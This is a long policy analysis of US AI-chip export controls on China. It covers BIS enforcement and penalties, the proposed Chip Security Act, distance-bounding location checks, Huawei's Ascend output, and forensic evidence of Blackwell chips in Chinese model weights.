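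In China, a BIS officer needs the commerce ministry's cooperation to visit a company. Since October 2022, if delays keep BIS from checking a company within 60 days, it can put the company on the Unverified List, which takes away license exceptions. After another 60 days, it can move the company to the Entity List. Kurland (2024), a BIS enforcement official, testified that the agency had put 63 parties on the Unverified List in 2023, 31 of them Chinese companies that had not scheduled checks in time.

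The Commerce Department's inspector general examined BIS checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that staff did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavorable result (Commerce OIG, 2026). Replicas with genuine serial-number stickers, like those alleged in the Supermicro case, may also fool an officer who counts servers and reads their labels.

Congress has begun to give BIS more money. The agency's enforcement unit had $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and $122 million in 2026. Kessler asked for $301 million for 2027, which would raise the number of positions from 299 to 669. Nvidia's data-center business takes in $122 million, the unit's 2026 budget, about every two and a half hours. The whole agency had $235 million in 2026 and was seeking $450 million, according to Mondaq.

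More positions would probably help, though it is hard to say how many BIS needs. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reviewed the years 2013 to 2024 and found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and worked out its needs one budget at a time. More money won't quickly fix the shortage of Chinese speakers, which a Senate report described in Fortune (2024) gave as one reason Chinese companies were able to evade the controls.

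### Disclosure, fines and blacklisting

A company that discovers its own violation can report it to BIS. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, voluntary disclosure generally halves the starting point for a fine, while deliberately not disclosing a significant violation counts against the company. This works well for honest mistakes, such as a shipping department misreading a classification, but does little about smuggling, because people who relabel servers to hide them are unlikely to report themselves.

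Under a bill called the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, whistleblowers whose information leads to a penalty could receive 10% to 30% of the fine, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Paying for tips seems a good idea, given that Singapore's fraud case began with an anonymous tip.

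BIS can impose civil fines without going to a criminal court. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, BIS's enforcement chief, Peters (2026), put the maximum for each violation at about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. He called this too low and noted that the law on arms exports allows about $1.2 million. The difference matters only for small deals, because the maximum fine for a sale of two AI servers at $300,000 each is already $1.2 million, twice the sale's value.

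Large fines have become more common. Kessler testified that BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million for illegally exporting chipmaking equipment to a company on the Entity List. Peters described this as the statutory maximum, which means the equipment was worth about $126 million. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, paid $95 million over exports to companies on the Entity List.

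Neither official mentioned a civil fine for selling AI chips, and in those cases they pointed to arrests and indictments. Fines don't work well against smugglers anyway, because a shell company can close before it pays. Even a dealer who does pay may still profit. If he makes a 50% profit on each shipment and the fine is twice the shipment's value, he makes money on average as long as BIS catches fewer than one shipment in four, leaving aside seizures and prison.

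BIS can also put a foreign company on the Entity List. This requires no trial and works on companies that would ignore a fine, but the owners can register a new company, which BIS then has to find. A denial order goes further and bars a named party from taking part in any export of American goods.

### Prosecution, and what the seller knew

The Justice Department can prosecute people who violate the export rules willfully, meaning they knew their conduct was unlawful. Each violation carries up to 20 years in prison. BIS supports extending the usual time limit for bringing cases from five years to ten, according to Mondaq. More time would help in slow investigations such as the one into Megaspeed.

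What a seller knew is usually the hardest thing to prove. Suppose a California server maker sells machines to a distributor in Taiwan. The distributor sells them to a dealer in Singapore, who sells them to a company in Malaysia, which sends them to Shenzhen. Until November 2026, every sale except the last could be legal without a license if the seller did not know where the machines would end up. Each company could also show a signed statement from its customer about the end user.

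To fine the server maker for diversion, BIS would have to show that when the company shipped the machines, it was aware of a high probability that they would go to China. A salesman who suspects this has a strong incentive not to ask. Under the EAR, deliberately avoiding the facts counts as knowledge, but proving it usually requires internal messages, and in this example most of those would be on phones and servers in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia.

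A Senate report on American chips in Russia, quoted by Kharon, accused some companies of "conducting cursory checks on their customers" and disclaiming responsibility for their distributors. Manufacturers reply that they can't follow every part through thousands of resellers. That defense is fair for a five-dollar component but weak for a $300,000 server, which has a serial number and needs maintenance.

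BIS recently reduced what it has to prove to establish a violation. Since 19 November 2026, shipping a controlled chip to Malaysia or Singapore without a license has been a violation regardless of what the seller knew, unless the recipient is American or the shipment is otherwise exempt. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* reports that Nvidia stopped shipping to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand because of the new rules. A buyer can still lie in a license application, but BIS can now question the buyer before the chips leave.

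### What Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan enforce

These governments apply their own laws, which cover only part of what the American rules forbid.

Malaysia comes closest to enforcing the American controls. Since July 2025 it has required a permit and 30 days' notice to export American high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. Customs officers can therefore stop a shipment to China under the country's Strategic Trade Act if they find it.

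Singapore controls goods on lists that many countries have agreed on, but not goods that only the United States lists, such as those under 3A090, so its prosecutors have had to rely on fraud law.

Taiwan requires permits for "strategic high-tech commodities", and in June 2025 it added Huawei and the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC to its list of restricted companies. Anyone who exports controlled goods to a restricted destination without a permit can face up to five years in prison. Taiwan's cooperation is especially valuable because its factories make most of the chips and assemble many of the servers.

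### How a delay reveals a distance

An inspection shows only what is in a data center on the day of the visit. A chip connected to the internet could report its location every hour, but a smuggler could easily fake an ordinary location report. The proposed solution is to time the chip's reply to a signal from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the server.

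Stefan Brands and David Chaum described the principle, distance bounding, in 1993. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and sends the signature back, and the server times the exchange. The signature proves which chip answered, and because the number is new each time, the operator cannot replay an old answer.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip's distance $d$ in kilometers is therefore at most

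$$d \le \frac{200 \times t}{2} = 100\,t$$

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds. The chip is then within 400 km. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there needs at least

$$\frac{2 \times 2{,}600}{200} = 26 \text{ milliseconds}$$

A smuggler can't get around this by putting a relay in Singapore, because the relay would have to send the number to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the signature. Radio signals travel faster than light in fiber, at about 300 km per millisecond, but even over a perfect radio link the round trip would take more than 17 milliseconds.

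Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra are also within 400 km of Singapore, so one server is not enough to determine which country the chip is in, but it is enough to check whether the chip has gone to China. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so any reply in under 19 milliseconds rules out Hainan and everywhere farther away. Several servers in different places can narrow the location down further.

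The measurement gives only a maximum distance. Cables take detours and routers delay data, so a chip in Johor might take 30 milliseconds to reply on a bad connection. A slow reply does not prove that the chip was smuggled. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer.

### What the method needs

**Servers close to the chips** matter most near China's borders. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a server there would need to receive a chip's reply within 1.5 milliseconds to show that the chip had not crossed the border. In Singapore, a much slower reply would be enough.

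**Fast signatures** are just as important. If a chip takes 30 milliseconds to sign, the test can't rule out that it is 3,000 km away, even if it is next door. The tester can subtract the signing time only if it is sure that nobody can make the chip sign faster. Alternatively, the chip can do the slow cryptography before or after the timed part, as in Brands and Chaum's design.

Checking a chip's location requires a key that never leaves the chip. If a smuggler copied the key, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer location checks on behalf of a processor in Shenzhen. Extracting a key is difficult, but in 2025 university researchers extracted such keys from Intel server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. When every chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat the work for each one, which would be slow for a cluster of 10,000. A software flaw that exposed all the keys at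 once would be much worse.

### What a location check cannot show

A location check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. For an H100 in Johor, the result is the same whether Alibaba or a Malaysian bank rents it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has warned "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to limit Chinese clients to 49%. Checking that limit requires customer records.

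Location checks also cannot locate a chip that does not respond. A smuggler can cut a data center off from the internet and still train models in it. The authorities could not tell whether the chip had been disconnected, had broken or was in storage. But they would know when it last responded and which company had it then, which is more than BIS often knows today.

### Nvidia's software

In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a feature based on this principle. The optional software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. It uses the security functions that let recent Nvidia chips prove their identity. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was looking into support for the older Hopper and Ampere generations, which include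 the H100 and A100.

The software is now part of Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia markets to data centers mainly for monitoring the health of their chips. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, they will use it to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits." Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery and to appoint a chief compliance officer.

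Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-center chips, which may be fewer than Megaspeed alone has imported. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize companies that ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. A front company might also escape the requirement by claiming not to be a neocloud.

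No independent trial of the software appears to have been published, so its accuracy and resistance to tampering are hard to judge. But Nvidia has stopped treating chip tracking as impractical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports such a mandate, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not confirm his account, but the announcement of 30 November makes it easy to believe.

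### The Chip Security Act

The mandate Foster supports is the Chip Security Act. The version introduced in May 2025 would have required location verification on exported chips within 180 days (U.S. Congress). The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

The version offered as an addition to the annual defense bill in June is looser than the original. It would require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-center chips within a year of becoming law, and Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, lists four kinds:

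- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by a trusted server, as described above;
- anything else that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chips.

Commerce would choose among these and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also choose to keep a register of where each exported chip is and who uses it.

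The choice matters because smugglers already know how to get around inspections and signed statements. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, which gives an operator time to move chips around. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but this objection doesn't depend on it. Rehman adds that Commerce might not have to require better mechanisms until about four years after the bill becomes law.

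The wording weakened between March and June. The March text that Rehman quotes required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable" and a rule making companies report chips that fail verification. In the June text, the requirement depends on what Commerce recommends after its own study, and the reporting rule is optional. Commerce could also waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and met two further conditions.

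On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval lawmakers needed to put the bill in the final defense package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The article cited unnamed people who said that the bill had undergone "minimal changes". It was not yet law, but its chances are good because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades. If the president signs it in December and the June deadlines survive, Commerce will have to propose rules by about September 2027 and finish them by December.

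### Objections and replies

A tracking mechanism could give hackers a new target. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objected to an earlier version, warning that attackers might learn where the American government keeps its chips, or even disable them. The June text excludes chips in the United States, and a timed reply reveals little about a chip's location to anyone who can't already communicate with it. But Nvidia sells the same chips at home and abroad, so a flaw in shared software could still affect American users. Independent testing before a mandate would address much of this objection.

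Foreign buyers may also dislike hardware that reports its location to Washington. Three companies that make location technology replied that verification would speed up export approvals and increase sales, according to Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which relayed an NBC report. They admitted that they would benefit from the bill. The June text still gives their argument some support, because it asks Commerce to recommend looser controls for countries that accept verified chips. A data center in Malaysia might well accept tracking in exchange for a quick license, but the objection is much stronger if it gets nothing in return.

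Chinese officials have already voiced this suspicion in the dispute over alleged backdoors in the H20. The bill would also cover licensed exports, so a Chinese company that lawfully bought an H200 would have to accept some mechanism for checking its location. Inspections might satisfy the requirement without new software, but Beijing would probably object to those too. No technical design is likely to win Beijing's approval, because it also wants to protect Chinese chip makers.

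The software's cost should be modest, and the June text rules out using the bill to require physical changes to chips for location checks. Dealing with false alarms could cost more. Suppose two million chips abroad were subject to location checks and 0.5% of them failed to respond each month because they were broken or unplugged. BIS would have 10,000 unresponsive chips to account for every month, and its officers make about 1,400 checks a year. One visit can cover many chips, and operators could explain most of the failures themselves, but BIS would then be relying on the operators' word again for the chips it did not inspect.

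### Location checks and remote shutdown

A location check carries very different risks from a "kill switch", which turns a chip off remotely, though critics often treat the two as the same. An attacker who took over a location system could learn roughly where chips are or make honest operators look suspicious, but would need a kill switch to shut down a hospital's computers or a country's cloud services by turning off their chips.

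In August 2025 Nvidia argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would exploit them, as Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. This is a strong argument against secret remote control but a weak one against location software that a customer knowingly installs. Nvidia now requires some customers to install such software.

The June text provides that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or "geofencing", which would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. But it does not ban Commerce from requiring either one, and the same passage leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers unchanged, so a future administration could still try to impose a shutdown requirement under existing export law.

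A shutdown mechanism would make a smuggled chip useless, whereas a location check would leave it working and only show BIS that it had probably left its approved location. Engineers have proposed chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new authorization, so that a smuggler could not avoid the control by disconnecting them. But a failure in the authorization system would also stop lawful data centers, and their owners would have to trust the United States to keep renewing the authorization.

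## What the controls have done to China's computing power

The controls have clearly reduced the number of advanced chips in China. They have had less effect on the computing power available to Chinese companies, because those companies also rent chips abroad. Any effect on the quality of Chinese models is much harder to find, since the best ones trail the best American models by only a few months. People who disagree about whether the controls work are often judging them by different measures.

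### A Huawei chip and an Nvidia chip compared

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips, though other companies, including Cambricon, Baidu and Alibaba, also design them. Its chip for 2026 is the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor. The 950PR, in mass production since early 2026, has cheap and fairly slow memory. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of the year, has high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI, a research organization, compares both with Nvidia's products in *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026). Each version does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 8,000.

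| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (Huawei's main chip in 2025) | about 12,800 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 4.0 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 8.0 |

The B300, which together with the newer Rubin makes up most of Nvidia's 2026 output, has 6.75 times the TPP of a 950DT and twice the memory bandwidth. The 950DT has about half the TPP of an H100 but slightly more bandwidth, so it is better suited to running models than to training them. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much TPP per dollar.

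These are peak figures, and Huawei's chips tend to fall further short of their peak than Nvidia's do because Huawei's software is less mature. The 910C has 81% of an H100's TPP, but it delivered about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100 inference*.

Oddly, the 950 has less arithmetic power than the chip it replaces. The 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, many of which TSMC made before it cut off Sophgo. Huawei now depends much more on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC and has shrunk the two dies to about 400 square millimeters each. Epoch AI thinks the reason is yield, the share of dies that work. In the simplest model, defects land at random on the wafer and a single one ruins a die. With $D$ defects per unit of area, the yield of a die with area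 $A$ is

$$Y = e^{-AD}$$

The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's AI dies worked. If that figure applies to the 665-square-millimeter die, the defect density $D$ is about 0.14 per square centimeter, and about 58% of 400-square-millimeter dies would work. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. SMIC would get about 32 working large dies per wafer, enough for 16 chips, or 82 small ones, enough for 41. Together, the 41 weaker chips would have about 60% more TPP than the 16 stronger ones. SMIC does not publish its yields, and it makes the 950 on a newer process, so the real numbers may be quite different.

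### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. For the 2026 figure, it estimated how much memory Huawei could get from each source and how many chips that memory would supply. The last column of the table converts the chips to "H100-equivalents" by multiplying their number by their TPP and dividing by the H100's TPP.

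| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 350,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The column adds up to 890,000, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. On these estimates, Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the extreme end of Epoch AI's range. The total memory bandwidth of Huawei's chips will be 5% to 6% of Nvidia's.

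Other estimates are similar. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a report in EE Times China that Huawei would raise its capacity to 1.6 million units in 2026, including about 600,000 910Cs. WireScreen, a data company, cites an assessment by the Council on Foreign Relations that puts Huawei at about 2% of Nvidia's computing power from 2025 to 2027. But the estimates are not fully independent. Half of the units in Epoch AI's estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, come from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship.

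Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Across 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 per chip, far below the assumed price of a 950DT. These figures could still be consistent if the 950PR is much cheaper or if Huawei keeps many chips for its own data centers.

The 950DT figures are the least certain, since Huawei did not plan to release the chip until the last quarter of 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November, and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source. If Huawei made no 950DTs in 2026, its output would fall to about 730,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.2% of Nvidia's.

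### The shortage of memory

Huawei's bottleneck is HBM, not processor dies, as *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) argued. A rough calculation supports this. The 1.07 million 950s in the table need 2.14 million dies. At 82 good dies per wafer, that is about 26,000 wafers a year, or 2,200 a month. Tom's Hardware puts planned 2026 capacity on processes of 22 nanometers and below at 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Much of that capacity is too old for AI chips or goes to phones, but SMIC's yields would have to be far below 58% for dies to become the tighter limit.

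Chinese companies could buy HBM from South Korea until the end of 2024, and a teardown found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C. According to Epoch AI, they had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks by the time the American controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascends. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Some HBM still reached China after the controls began. SemiAnalysis, where Patel and his colleagues work, traced a scheme in which a packager attached Samsung HBM to a cheap chip with weak solder so that the buyer could remove the memory. Chips with foreign HBM make up about 44% of the H100-equivalents in the table.

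CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding its production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SemiAnalysis estimates that it will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as Cambricon and others compete for it. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

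Huawei's computing output stays a small percentage of Nvidia's even though China's memory production grows quickly. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers can give Huawei, and by 2028 it will have 11 times as much. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. In a scenario Epoch AI considers optimistic, China would produce two million memory wafers a month by 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of Nvidia's expected output for 2028.

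### How the tool and memory controls cause the limits

The American export control on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has the most direct effect. Huawei was using Korean HBM and would presumably have bought more. Instead, it designed the 950PR around slower memory, with half the 910C's bandwidth, and reserved its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

The effect of the tool controls on Chinese HBM is less certain. Manufacturers have to connect the memory dies in a stack through thousands of tiny vertical channels. If each of eight layers has a 95% chance of being good, only about two thirds of the stacks work. Restrictions on equipment make this harder, but even Samsung, with access to every tool on the market, took more than a year to get its HBM3E accepted by Nvidia. CXMT would probably be behind without any controls, though by less.

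For processors, the main obstacle is lithography. China cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines, so SMIC uses older ones, which can print lines no closer than about 80 nanometers apart in a single exposure. To print finer patterns, SMIC has to split each one over several exposures and align them almost perfectly. Every extra exposure takes time and makes defects more likely. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay about that far behind until 2030.

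The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the December 2024 rule that its new controls were meant to "impair the capability to produce" advanced chips, because China wants a semiconductor industry that does not depend on foreigners. The controls have been less effective at stopping new plants. SMIC wants to raise its output of 7- and 5-nanometer wafers fivefold over two years, to 100,000 a month, according to Tom's Hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* reports that Chinese factories have tens of billions of dollars' worth of American, Dutch and Japanese equipment. China can therefore make more chips of roughly the current quality, as long as it has memory for them, but has trouble making better ones.

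Huawei tries to make up for its less powerful chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 910Cs, which together have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4.9 million, against 3.9 million for an Nvidia rack of 72 GB300s. Its next system is supposed to link 8,192 chips. But chips at opposite ends of a system that large have to share connections, and Huawei does not publish measurements of how much this slows them down.

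### Shares of the world's computing power

Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate draws on customs records and includes chips China makes itself. Smuggled chips account for perhaps a third of the Chinese total. The ratio of about seven to one is between two other estimates. The Institute for Progress gave the United States a fivefold advantage in AI supercomputers in 2025, and Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* put the overall advantage at around tenfold in April 2026. The Federal Reserve warns that data on Chinese systems are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

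The gap is wider between the two countries' largest data centers. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A single large training run needs its chips close together, so developers can use only part of their country's total computing power for one model.

Rented chips raise China's share, but nobody knows by how much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud providers, out of about 20 million sold worldwide since 2022. Together with the roughly 2 million in China, that would give them between 13% and more than half of the world's total. The upper figure is roughly what remains after American AI developers have taken their share, and Chinese companies are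 very unlikely to be renting nearly all of it.

The effect of the controls also depends on what China would have bought without them. Nvidia said in 2023 that China had historically provided 20% to 25% of its data-center revenue. If Chinese buyers had kept that share, China would have at least twice its present computing power. But American companies have increased their spending so fast since then that China's share might have fallen even without the controls. Beijing has also added to the shortage by turning away H20 and H200 chips that Washington had approved.

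### What Chinese developers say, and which chips they use

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never held the company back and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Moonshot ran out of capacity for its Kimi K3 model and put new subscribers on a waiting list, according to the Tom's Hardware article *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Martin Lau of Tencent expects the remote access rule to slow the training of the company's next model.

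Moonshot turned away paying customers, which it would be very unlikely to do unless it was short of chips. This is better evidence than a company's own statements, since a company that trails its competitors has a reason to blame a shortage.

Chinese chips have made more progress in running models than in training them. DeepSeek worked with Huawei so that its V4 model could run on Ascend chips from the day it was released in April 2026. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek warned V4 would have limited throughput until large 950PR systems "ship at scale" in the second half of the year. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks without failing. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete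 a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024, over 90% were trained on Western hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Some developers report using other hardware. In an audit of the 4,000 most-downloaded open models, Zhipu was the only notable laboratory found to disclose training on Ascend chips (Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*). The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on its own AI chips. Both accounts come from the developers themselves, and many other developers don't disclose what hardware they use.

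### How far behind Chinese models are

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this lag is a rough measure of the gap between the countries. It can overstate the gap because some Chinese developers keep their best models closed, or understate it because American developers sometimes finish a model months before they release it.

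The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If both countries grow at that rate, a sevenfold advantage amounts to a lead of

$$\frac{\ln 7}{\ln 2.5} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

but the models are only four to seven months apart.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in published models

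On 12 November 2026, UnemploymentLabs, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported that six recent Chinese models carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not sell to Chinese companies without a license. The models are DeepSeek-V4-Flash and V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash.

The method relies on the random numbers that software assigns to a model's parameters at the start of training. They come from a generator called Philox, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. The chip divides the work of generating them among 2,048 threads per processor core (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*). Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, have 132 cores and therefore 270,336 threads. The B200 and B300 have 148 cores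 and 303,104 threads, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152 cores and 311,296 threads.

In simplified form, each thread fills one position, skips ahead by the total number of threads, and fills another. Position 290,000 gets the second number from thread 19,664 on an H100, but the first number from thread 290,000 on a B200. So the same seed puts different values in the same position, depending on the number of cores.

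Training then changes almost all of these values, but leaves a few unchanged, such as those for symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

He also tested the result on real hardware. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of parameters bit for bit and 16 more very closely. Training had partly changed the other eight. An H100 reproduced none of the 469. For the older DeepSeek-V3, an H100 matched all 57,344 surviving values and a B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), a Russian news report. That fits DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s, which have the same number of cores as an H100.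 The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware (Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*).

A match of 445 rows to the last bit cannot be a coincidence. The only other explanation the researchers found is an AMD MI300X set up to imitate the Blackwell layout. They ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and think it very unlikely for the others. Exporting the AMD chip to China also requires a license.

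But the traces identify only the chip that filled in the starting values. A developer could set those values on a Blackwell and train the model on another chip, although it would have little reason to. The study also cautions that it does not establish a violation, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, because the weights contain no information about where the chips were or how the developers got access to them. The chips may have been in a rented data center in Malaysia, which imported an estimated 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in 2024 and 2025, according to Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*.

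Few outsiders have checked DePue's results so far. He says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed them, but he does not name the researchers, and both companies compete with the developers in question. By mid-November, the public code covered only five sets of weights, and no outside group had repeated all the hardware tests.

American officials had already made similar claims. In February an unnamed official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, and would remove the evidence (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)). In the summer Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that Moonshot had bought servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand. The study supports the officials' claims about the type of chip but cannot test where the chips were used.

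The researchers also estimated that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They have little confidence in these numbers, which depend on guesses about training data and efficiency. That many B200s are equivalent to about 27,000 H100s, or a little over 1% of the computing power in China.

### Why the gap is small

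That percentage largely explains how Chinese models can be only months behind when China's computing power is years behind. Even if the controls removed most of a country's computing power, the rest could be enough to train several strong models. A small gap between models is therefore weak evidence that the controls had no effect, because without them there might be no gap, or Chinese models might be ahead.

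The controls have plainly made good chips scarce in China. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), a paper from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that hardware controls are futile, based on evidence that Tencent was using restricted chips and getting around the need for them. But if the controls did not bind at all, Chinese developers would have about as many chips as they could afford. Instead, they have waiting lists, and some buyers in China pay triple the earlier price for an H200 server. Huawei's chips do not seem to be a full replacement either, since traces in the weights suggest that at least four companies did not train their best models on them.

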